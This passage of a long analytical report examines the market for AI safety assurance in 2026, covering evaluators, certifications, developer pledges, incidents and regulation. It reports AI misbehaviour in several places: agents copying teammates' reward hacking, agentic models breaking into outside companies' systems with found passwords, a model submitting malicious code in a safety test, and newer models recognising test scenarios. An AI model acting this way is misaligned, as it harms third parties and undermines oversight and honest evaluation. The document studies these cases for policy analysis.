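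Agents may also behave worse around other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had worked, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. A company that runs a team of agents can't assume that the team will cheat as rarely as one agent does alone.

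### What auditors are allowed to see

Outside evaluators have usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers). The paper's example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it.

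Apollo also points out that the risk depends on the company as well as the model. An evaluator who sees only the model can't tell whether the developer's monitoring covers all of its internal agents or how staff respond to alarms. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

AI companies agreed to something like this in September 2026. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a developer would make specific claims about safety, and the evaluator would try to prove or disprove each one and publish the result. This would tell buyers much more than a general assurance that someone had examined the system. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but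 its warnings would apply to any evaluator.

Access can also make an evaluator less independent. An evaluator who works inside a company for months needs its permission to be there and probably gets to know its staff. If the company can choose the evaluator, end the arrangement or delay publication, the evaluator has a reason to soften criticism. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

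Buyers also have to judge the auditors. The UK government found that the quality of AI assurance services is unclear. Certificates of competence exist, but UKAS, the national accreditation service, has not accredited any of the issuers. The government also cites the World Privacy Forum, which estimated that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves lead to harm. The government decided that the market was too young for a scheme to accredit assurance firms, and that a voluntary code of ethics and a list of necessary skills should come first. For now, Akerlof's problem applies to auditors as well as AI systems, because buyers can't easily tell good auditors from bad ones.

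### Certificates without checks

Some certifiers have barely checked what they certified, and the best-documented cases come from outside AI. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, told the public that it reviewed every certified site each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times, and the company settled the case.

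The economist Benjamin Edelman had already compared certified and uncertified websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. Sites with TRUSTe's certificate were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A certificate that lets through every unsafe agent, as in the lemons example, is useless, but buyers who preferred TRUSTe-certified sites would have done worse than buyers who ignored the certificate. The likely reason is that dubious sites had more to gain from a seal of approval, so they were keener to apply.

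Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports much more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a common fund, and other people repeated some of their measurements. They reported more honestly, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

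This is strong evidence because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat measurements. A regulator could also penalize the plants, whereas an AI supplier with a bad report might lose only some sales. Under most certificates for AI agents, including AIUC-1, the supplier still chooses and pays its auditor.

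### Whether ratings predict incidents

A safety rating is useful to a buyer only if products with better ratings cause less harm. Car ratings have met this condition. In 2011 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with its top side-crash rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with its lowest. The comparison accounted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

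A similar study of AI agents would need a record of real incidents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents. Of these, 217 involve reward hacking and 622 involve destructive actions such as deleting files, though the categories overlap somewhat. The project rates 121 incidents as severe.

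These complaints can't yet validate a rating. Nobody has verified them, an AI model sorted them into categories, and sources such as GitHub and Hacker News over-represent programmers. Most importantly, the list doesn't adjust for how much people use each model. If one model has 100 complaints and another has 20, but the first does ten times as much work, the first has half as many complaints per job.

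A convincing study would record the ratings first, then count incidents per job over the following months, comparing models that do similar work. It would also have to check that the ratings help predict incidents beyond what buyers already know, such as a model's release date, since newer models may both score better and cause fewer incidents. Ideally, a company would assign similar jobs at random to a highly rated model and a poorly rated one, with people ready to catch serious mistakes.

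Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose the poorly rated model causes one serious incident per 10,000 jobs and the highly rated model causes one per 20,000. Researchers would need about 470,000 jobs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few buyers have that many, but a large provider does, and a group of insurers could combine their clients' records. Researchers would also have to look for victims who aren't customers, because people harmed by somebody else's agent may not know which model was responsible.

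No study of this kind could validate a rating for catastrophic risk, because it would be unacceptable to wait for enough catastrophes to test the rating. Researchers could instead check whether it predicts near misses, such as cases in which a request for help with a weapon got past the safeguards before a human reviewer noticed. But the model most likely to cause a near miss may not be the one most likely to cause a disaster.

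## Whether developers act more safely under commercial pressure

Buyers who can't rank two AI models in advance can still cancel a contract if the supplier drops a safety pledge or its model breaks into a third party's computers, and investors can sell the supplier's shares. Both groups had several chances to do so in 2026. Developers became more careful in some ways that year, but there is little evidence that customers or shareholders caused the change. Competition for customers also helped to undo one of the industry's best-known promises.

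### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged not to develop or release models until it had strong enough protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge, with a version that separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now sets itself non-binding public goals and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

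Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results were ready. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might find it impossible to achieve the strictest protections alone. For example, Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

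Anthropic emphasized competition more when it spoke to journalists. The news site Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

These explanations overlap. A developer that can't build a required safeguard can delay release until it can. Waiting is expensive mainly because rivals would keep releasing models and take its customers, so the difficulty of the safeguards would have mattered much less to a company with no competitors.

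Developers don't seem to have removed any safeguard already in use because of competition. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run filters on its more capable models to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost has been reasonable. It gave up a promise about future models, whose safeguards might cost far more.

No customer is known to have asked Anthropic to drop the pledge, and there is no sign that many left because it did. Its revenue kept growing quickly until the third quarter, when growth slowed. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to OpenAI's impressive new model, users' dislike of several versions of Claude, and problems with data retention in Claude Fable. The bank questionnaires described earlier cover data retention but not pledges to pause.

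People who follow AI safety reacted much more strongly. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that many now expected it to make only those safety efforts that wouldn't interfere much with its business. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May. Rules that a developer can rewrite this easily don't bind it tightly, whatever each version contains.

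### A protest and a record share sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It also says that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety pledges, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

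Investors bought the shares despite the protest. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97 on the first day, up from an offer price of $83. By the following week the price had fallen into the $70s. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) links the fall to a wider sell-off caused by a scandal about the head of Nvidia. These events hid any effect the protest may have had on the share price.

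Investors had also been able to read about the same tension in Anthropic's own words for more than three weeks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that its success depends largely on building the best models. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Nolan also found a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

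Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. They are better evidence about investors, who could see that safety measures might fall behind and still paid a record sum.

Anthropic's outside shareholders can't use their votes to make the company safer or less cautious. Anthropic set up a trust, with no financial stake in the company, that generally chooses a majority of the board. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors can therefore put pressure on the company only through the share price, which affects the value of employees' stock and how cheaply the company can raise money.

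This structure could protect an unprofitable safety decision, but it might not in a bad year. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic did slow down twelve days after the protest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's behaviour and make it harder to steal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also defends the company's record, saying it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

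Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

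This is more than Mowshowitz had expected after reading the listing document, which suggested that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. It is also roughly what the old pledge was supposed to guarantee, but Anthropic is now free to decide otherwise next time.

Anthropic's six-week delay uses up a fairly small part of the time it has recently saved. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take 52 weeks takes 26, or 32 with the delay. But Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic may extend it in January if it isn't satisfied.

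Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement would probably be needed too.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward caution, and 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean news report, gives this as one explanation. But several other things happened at the same time:

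- According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), the shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before Amodei published the essay.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of encryption, after days of rumours about a breakthrough. Tangermann gives this most of the credit for the rise.
- Other companies' shares rose too. The security firm Cloudflare gained 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1% and Alphabet 7.4%, and none of them had delayed a model that day.
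- The price had recently been below $83, so some investors may simply have thought the shares were cheap.

Economists usually separate such causes by subtracting the movement the wider market explains. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, the market explains 2.9 percentage points and leaves 13. That multiple is a guess, because the shares had traded for only six days before. The remaining 13 points also still include the effect of the encryption news. Minute-by-minute prices around each piece of news would be more informative.

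The rise was also far too big to reflect investors' estimate of the delay's direct cost. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have increased that by a fifth, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, less than 1% of the roughly $190 billion the company gained in market value that day. Investors might worry much more about Anthropic losing its lead, but they could hardly judge that risk in an afternoon.

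The delay didn't scare investors away, which is mildly encouraging if you hope listed companies can show restraint. But Anthropic had planned to start training in November and announced the delay at the end of the month, so it may well have decided before its shares began trading, in which case investors can't have caused the delay through the share price. Anthropic also had plenty of cash and fast-growing sales when it decided, so Sharma's question about a missed target remains open.

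### Models that broke into other companies

In the summer of 2026, models from four large developers entered real companies' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models they were in a simulated security test, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In one case described by Mills, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), CNN reported a similar incident at Meta. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had entered three companies'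 systems.

Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. The company found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The harm from these incidents was almost entirely external. The companies whose systems the models entered hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and most of the developers' customers lost nothing. A bank that uses Claude to write code could reasonably decide that a faulty test setup at Anthropic had little to do with its own risk. But it might also worry that the agents it uses would be just as reckless with a password.

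The sales figures show no sign that customers worried. Anthropic made all of its disclosures during the third quarter, when its revenue rose by 45%. Revenue might still have grown faster without them. With 50% growth, for example, it would have been about $580 million higher, but the published total alone can't show such a loss. There are no public records of how many contracts the four developers lost, or of customers who demanded better terms because of the break-ins.

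Customers who wanted to punish a developer also had few good alternatives. Someone leaving Anthropic over the break-ins would probably have gone to OpenAI or Google, which had the same problem. When most of an industry has the same safety failure, it hardly affects which company customers choose, so competition gives each company little reason to fix it.

Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in its listing document and still raised a record sum from investors. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed by Morningstar, regards rogue models as a real investment risk, but mainly an operational one. Rolfes expects the costs to appear as lawsuits, stricter regulation, security spending, slower sales or damaged trust. Investors can put a price on these costs, most of which arise only if a court, a government or a customer reacts.

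Developers changed some of their practices. OpenAI brought in two outside investigators, one from a group built by donors, and Anthropic tightened its internal security and moved staff to safety work. OpenAI also let METR examine the system it uses to monitor its own models. It widened that monitoring after METR published a critical review in October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

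It is less clear whether the models became safer. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario. However, their outputs also stated more often that the scenario was a test, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

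The incidents probably affected developers mostly through public alarm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom".

### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a more measurable sacrifice in October, when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by Moonshot's previous model.

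Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain it would otherwise have made over the earlier model. The share of tasks that Kimi failed rose from 9.5% to 19%. That matters to a security firm trying to find weaknesses before criminals do, but a criminal can still use a model that passes 81% of the tasks.

The method suits a company that lets anyone download its model, as Moonshot did from 4 November. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude and suspend accounts, but Moonshot can't supervise copies on other people's computers, so it has to make the model itself less dangerous. A determined user with enough data could still train some of the dangerous ability back in.

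Losing some hacking ability doesn't seem to have hurt Kimi's overall standing. Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by 3 December Kimi led the models that anyone can download on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If most customers want help with ordinary programming, Moonshot loses little business by removing some hacking ability. This is good evidence that a developer facing competition can adopt a safeguard that loses it little business.

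This isn't evidence that customers wanted a model that is worse at hacking. Such a model mostly protects people other than the customers, and Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid blame for an attack or to stay on good terms with governments, including the American officials who control its access to advanced chips. Nothing published so far shows which of these motives it had.

### Character.AI runs out of money

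The firms in the cases above were large or growing. Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, was once worth more than $1 billion and then faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

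Character.AI went bankrupt after people accused it of selling a dangerous product. That would be strong evidence that liability worked only if the company's accounts showed that legal costs, settlements or the threat of them had caused the bankruptcy. Bankruptcies have many possible causes, and Character.AI might have run out of money without the lawsuits.

Liability is meant to compensate victims and discourage future harmful products, and the small sale price makes it worse at both. If families held valid claims of $100 million and Character.AI had no other creditors or assets, the families would get at most 32 cents for each dollar they were owed. Lawyers and lenders may be paid first, which would leave the families less, while any insurance would add to the total. American bankruptcy sales of this kind also often free the buyer from most old claims against the business, so the chatbots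 can keep running while the families seek payment from what remains of the company.

The threat of liability also weakens as a company declines, because it has less to lose from a lawsuit. Character.AI was worth over $1 billion at its peak and about 3% of that by the auction. When a company is struggling, it may also be most tempted to do whatever it takes to keep users. This is a good argument for buying insurance while the company can still afford it.

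The lawsuits concern the company's own users, whom the market is supposed to protect better than it protects strangers. But a lonely teenager has no staff to read questionnaires and contracts, as an airline does when it buys a customer-service agent, and may keep using a harmful chatbot for companionship.

The sale did bring one change that may protect children. Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, though the rest of the user data moves to the new owner (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The attorneys general of 42 states had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Their objection is a more likely reason for excluding minors' data than customer demand, though the buyer may also have wanted to avoid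 more lawsuits over children.

### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

Chatbot subscribers who thought developers were being too cautious sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026), they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower development.

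American competition law generally lets a company decide by itself to sell less or improve its product more slowly. It doesn't let rivals agree to do so, because customers could end up paying more for a worse product. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies reached an agreement, not just that their chief executives said similar things in public. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's call (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but those responses fall some way short of an agreement.

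Even if the suit fails, lawyers may now advise AI firms against discussing safety with each other. This matters because, in the race games described earlier, firms can stop racing at the expense of safety if each trusts the others to be careful, and talking is the obvious way to build that trust. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's survey for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

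The damages alone might not deter companies of this size. If a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the damages would be $120 million, which American law would triple to $360 million. A court order against future cooperation could matter much more.

An agreement to slow down also deserves legal suspicion because it could protect the leading developers from competition, and Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei proposed one. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.

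Anthropic's delay in November avoided this problem because the company acted alone. Most of Amodei's second essay is a proposal for legislation, which could slow every developer without an agreement among them. A company can therefore be careful without breaking competition law, which mainly limits private agreements that would make caution less expensive.

### Separating the pressures

Customers play a surprisingly small part in Amodei's explanation of the race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in it. He adds, "Sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers, or for media." If that is right, the market pressure on AI developers to act responsibly comes mostly from competition for researchers, who are scarce and often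 care about the risks.

Staff may also have influenced the delay. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company that depends on a few thousand unusually skilled people has to take such dissent seriously, even if its customers don't notice it.

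Customers can also leave a developer because it keeps a safeguard. In the best-documented case involving Anthropic, President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay their purchases or demand more protection in their contracts.

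The table lists the most likely source of pressure in five of the cases and the records that would confirm it. The sources, in the middle column, are judgements.

| What the developer did | Likeliest pressure | Records that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Competition from rivals | Internal estimates of the sales it would lose during a pause |
| Anthropic delayed its next model | Its leaders' own worries, then staff and critics | The date of the decision, and what its leaders had read by then |
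| OpenAI widened its monitoring | The outside evaluator | Any earlier plans for the same change |
| Moonshot removed cyberattack material | Unclear | Requests from customers or officials before training |
| Character.AI held back minors' accounts | State governments and the threat of lawsuits | Drafts of the sale agreement |

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could collect some of these records by noting when a team first proposed a safeguard, who opposed it and what persuaded the company to adopt it. This would be more reliable than asking executives afterwards, because a company has reasons to tell the public that it acted on principle and to tell investors that it was responding to customers.

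Outsiders could learn something from the timing of the break-ins, because the four developers disclosed them on different dates. Suppose a marketplace that sells access to many models had tracked the same businesses' weekly spending. If spending on Claude rose by 4% in the month after one of Anthropic's disclosures while spending on Google's Gemini rose by 7%, the difference would be

4% − 7% = −3 percentage points

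The comparison removes anything that affected both models equally, such as growing demand for AI. It can't remove the effect of a new model that one company happened to release that month, but Google's later disclosure provides a check. If Gemini then fell behind by a similar amount, the break-ins would be a much better explanation than coincidence.

Researchers could separate the influence of customers from that of recruits by comparing developers that sell mostly to businesses with those that sell mostly to consumers. Both kinds hire from the same small group of people. If both adopt a safeguard at about the same time, recruits or public pressure are the more likely cause. If only the developers that sell mostly to businesses adopt it, their customers probably had more influence.

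Faults that never reach the newspapers would help distinguish the influence of customers from that of the press. Business customers sometimes find a problem and report it privately. A developer that fixes such problems quickly is responding to its customers, whereas one that waits for a journalist to call is protecting its reputation. Developers' support records would contain the dates of the reports and fixes. The comparison should include faults that hurt only people who aren't customers, which customers have the least reason to report.

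## How much of the demand comes from government

Companies would still buy a lot of AI safety work if no law required it. An airline would test its chatbot, and a bank would ask whether a supplier trains models on the bank's data, because mistakes would cost them money. Companies would probably spend much less on protecting people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and less on documents that mainly serve to satisfy regulators.

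A company's compliance budget can badly overstate what a law adds. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year complying with an AI law, $600,000 on documents and $400,000 on tests, but would have spent $300,000 on tests without the law. The law accounts for 70% of the total spending but only a quarter of the spending on tests.

No published figures seem to show how much of the demand for AI safety comes from government. In the McKinsey survey described earlier, more businesses said the EU's data protection law had influenced their AI practices than said the same of either voluntary framework. Binding rules therefore seem to matter even when they weren't written mainly for AI.

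### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were likely to create the most work for assurance firms. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

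| What the rules cover | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency about AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged, except December 2026 for some systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
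| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The amending law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's overview of the rules, *AI Act*. The ban took effect in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it to tools made for this purpose and to general tools that predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The safeguards the regulation suggests include refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. The people in the images aren't the tool's customers, so here a government has created demand that buyers wouldn't have.

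The EU's high-risk rules will create less work for outside assessors than their name suggests, because most suppliers of hiring or credit software will be able to assess their own products. Among the listed uses, the main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their suppliers need an outside assessment unless they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. For AI in a medical device or another regulated product, the existing law on that product determines whether an outside assessment is needed, and the EU says explicitly that it isn't automatic. If a system that the EU's AI Office supervises needs an outside assessment, the European Commission will be responsible for it, so private firms may not get all of the remaining work.

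Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on how a supplier manages quality. The Commission hadn't yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. Without a standard, an auditor can test a system but can't promise the client that a regulator will accept the result.

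Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act for regulating too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone its requirements. If so, most of the demand should eventually return. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the changes don't suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models.

### What a delay does to spending

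A postponement can hurt assurance firms even if everyone expects the rules to arrive. Suppose compliance costs a company €1 million, and the company can earn 8% a year on money it hasn't spent yet. Waiting 16 months, the length of the delay for hiring and credit software, reduces the cost by about 10% in today's money. If the company also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the EU will drop the rule, the expected cost falls by about a third in total. A start-up that sells compliance software and has a year's cash left might run out of money before its customers need the software.

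There doesn't seem to be a published study of whether companies cut their spending after the postponement. The low investment in compliance start-ups is consistent with buyers waiting, but investors may have preferred other products. The age-check laws mentioned earlier are better evidence that a legal duty can create a market, since most websites had little reason to check anyone's age before those laws.

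### Three American states

American states regulate the developers of the most powerful models more directly. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's final version puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which must publish and follow a safety framework (Davis Polk, 2026). Neither law requires a company such as Ada, which builds on other firms' models, to buy anything.

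Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe how it will work from January 2028:

1. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.
2. Each developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident.
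3. Every year, the developer hires an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of such models.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any failures and recommends improvements.
5. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days and sends the report to the state.

This creates demand for checks on the harm that buyers' questionnaires mostly leave out, but the amount of money may be small. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, the total would be $50 million, about 8% of what safety start-ups raised from investors in 2025. The number of developers and the amount each would pay are guesses. Accounting firms may also get much of the work.

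The developer also writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. Because a developer that promises less is less likely to fail, it might respond to the law by writing a vaguer framework, much as Anthropic replaced a firm pledge with non-binding goals. Illinois makes that a little harder by requiring developers to publish and justify any important change.

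Fines are too small to deter developers of this size. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes at its third-quarter rate. A public report that a developer had broken its own safety rules could cost it much more if customers or recruits cared.

Three states can influence the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, and Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. But the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, so an auditor deciding whether to hire for 2028 has to consider that the law might not last.

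New York is also paying for some of the checking itself. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The same month, the governor established a research centre to examine whether AI systems are safe. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country. Public testers could find dangers that no customer would pay to look for, but they could also take business from private testers.

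### Britain's voluntary market

The UK is trying to expand AI assurance without making companies buy it. The UK government says its AI assurance market is larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. This is decent evidence that a market can grow without a law like the EU's. But British assurance firms also serve clients that sell in the EU, and British banks and hospitals already answer to regulators for mistakes, whether a person or an AI system makes them.

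The September 2025 roadmap identifies four barriers. One is quality, since buyers can't easily tell whether an assurance firm is any good. The government considered a quality mark for particular methods, such as a bias audit, but worried that it would be slow and expensive. Certifying security products under an older international scheme takes six months to a year on average, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model.

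A lack of skills is another barrier. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical performance. Firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or impractical.

Auditors also struggle to get the information they need, which can range from a few documents to full access to a model's inner workings, depending on the job. The government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried out a secure environment where an evaluator can test a model without taking away confidential information about it. If this works at scale, developers will have one less reason to refuse access.

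The fourth barrier is innovation. The government says it set up its £11 million fund because market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are "currently weak". A firm that invents a better test for dangerous abilities may have only a few possible customers, and those customers may not want to know the results.

In June 2026 the government's partners launched the consortium promised in the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. In its first year the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance workers need and list the information they need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A certificate for individual auditors may follow. The consortium launched nine months after the roadmap, and its first year's work runs until about June 2027, so it can't have changed the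 market much by December 2026.

techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says investors now require evidence of assurance, insurers consider it and purchasing teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. If that is true, the UK may not need a mandate for ordinary business risks. But techUK gives no figures, and its members include firms that sell assurance. The consortium's code and skills list could help a buyer choose a competent auditor. They give a company no new reason to hire one.

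### The government as a customer

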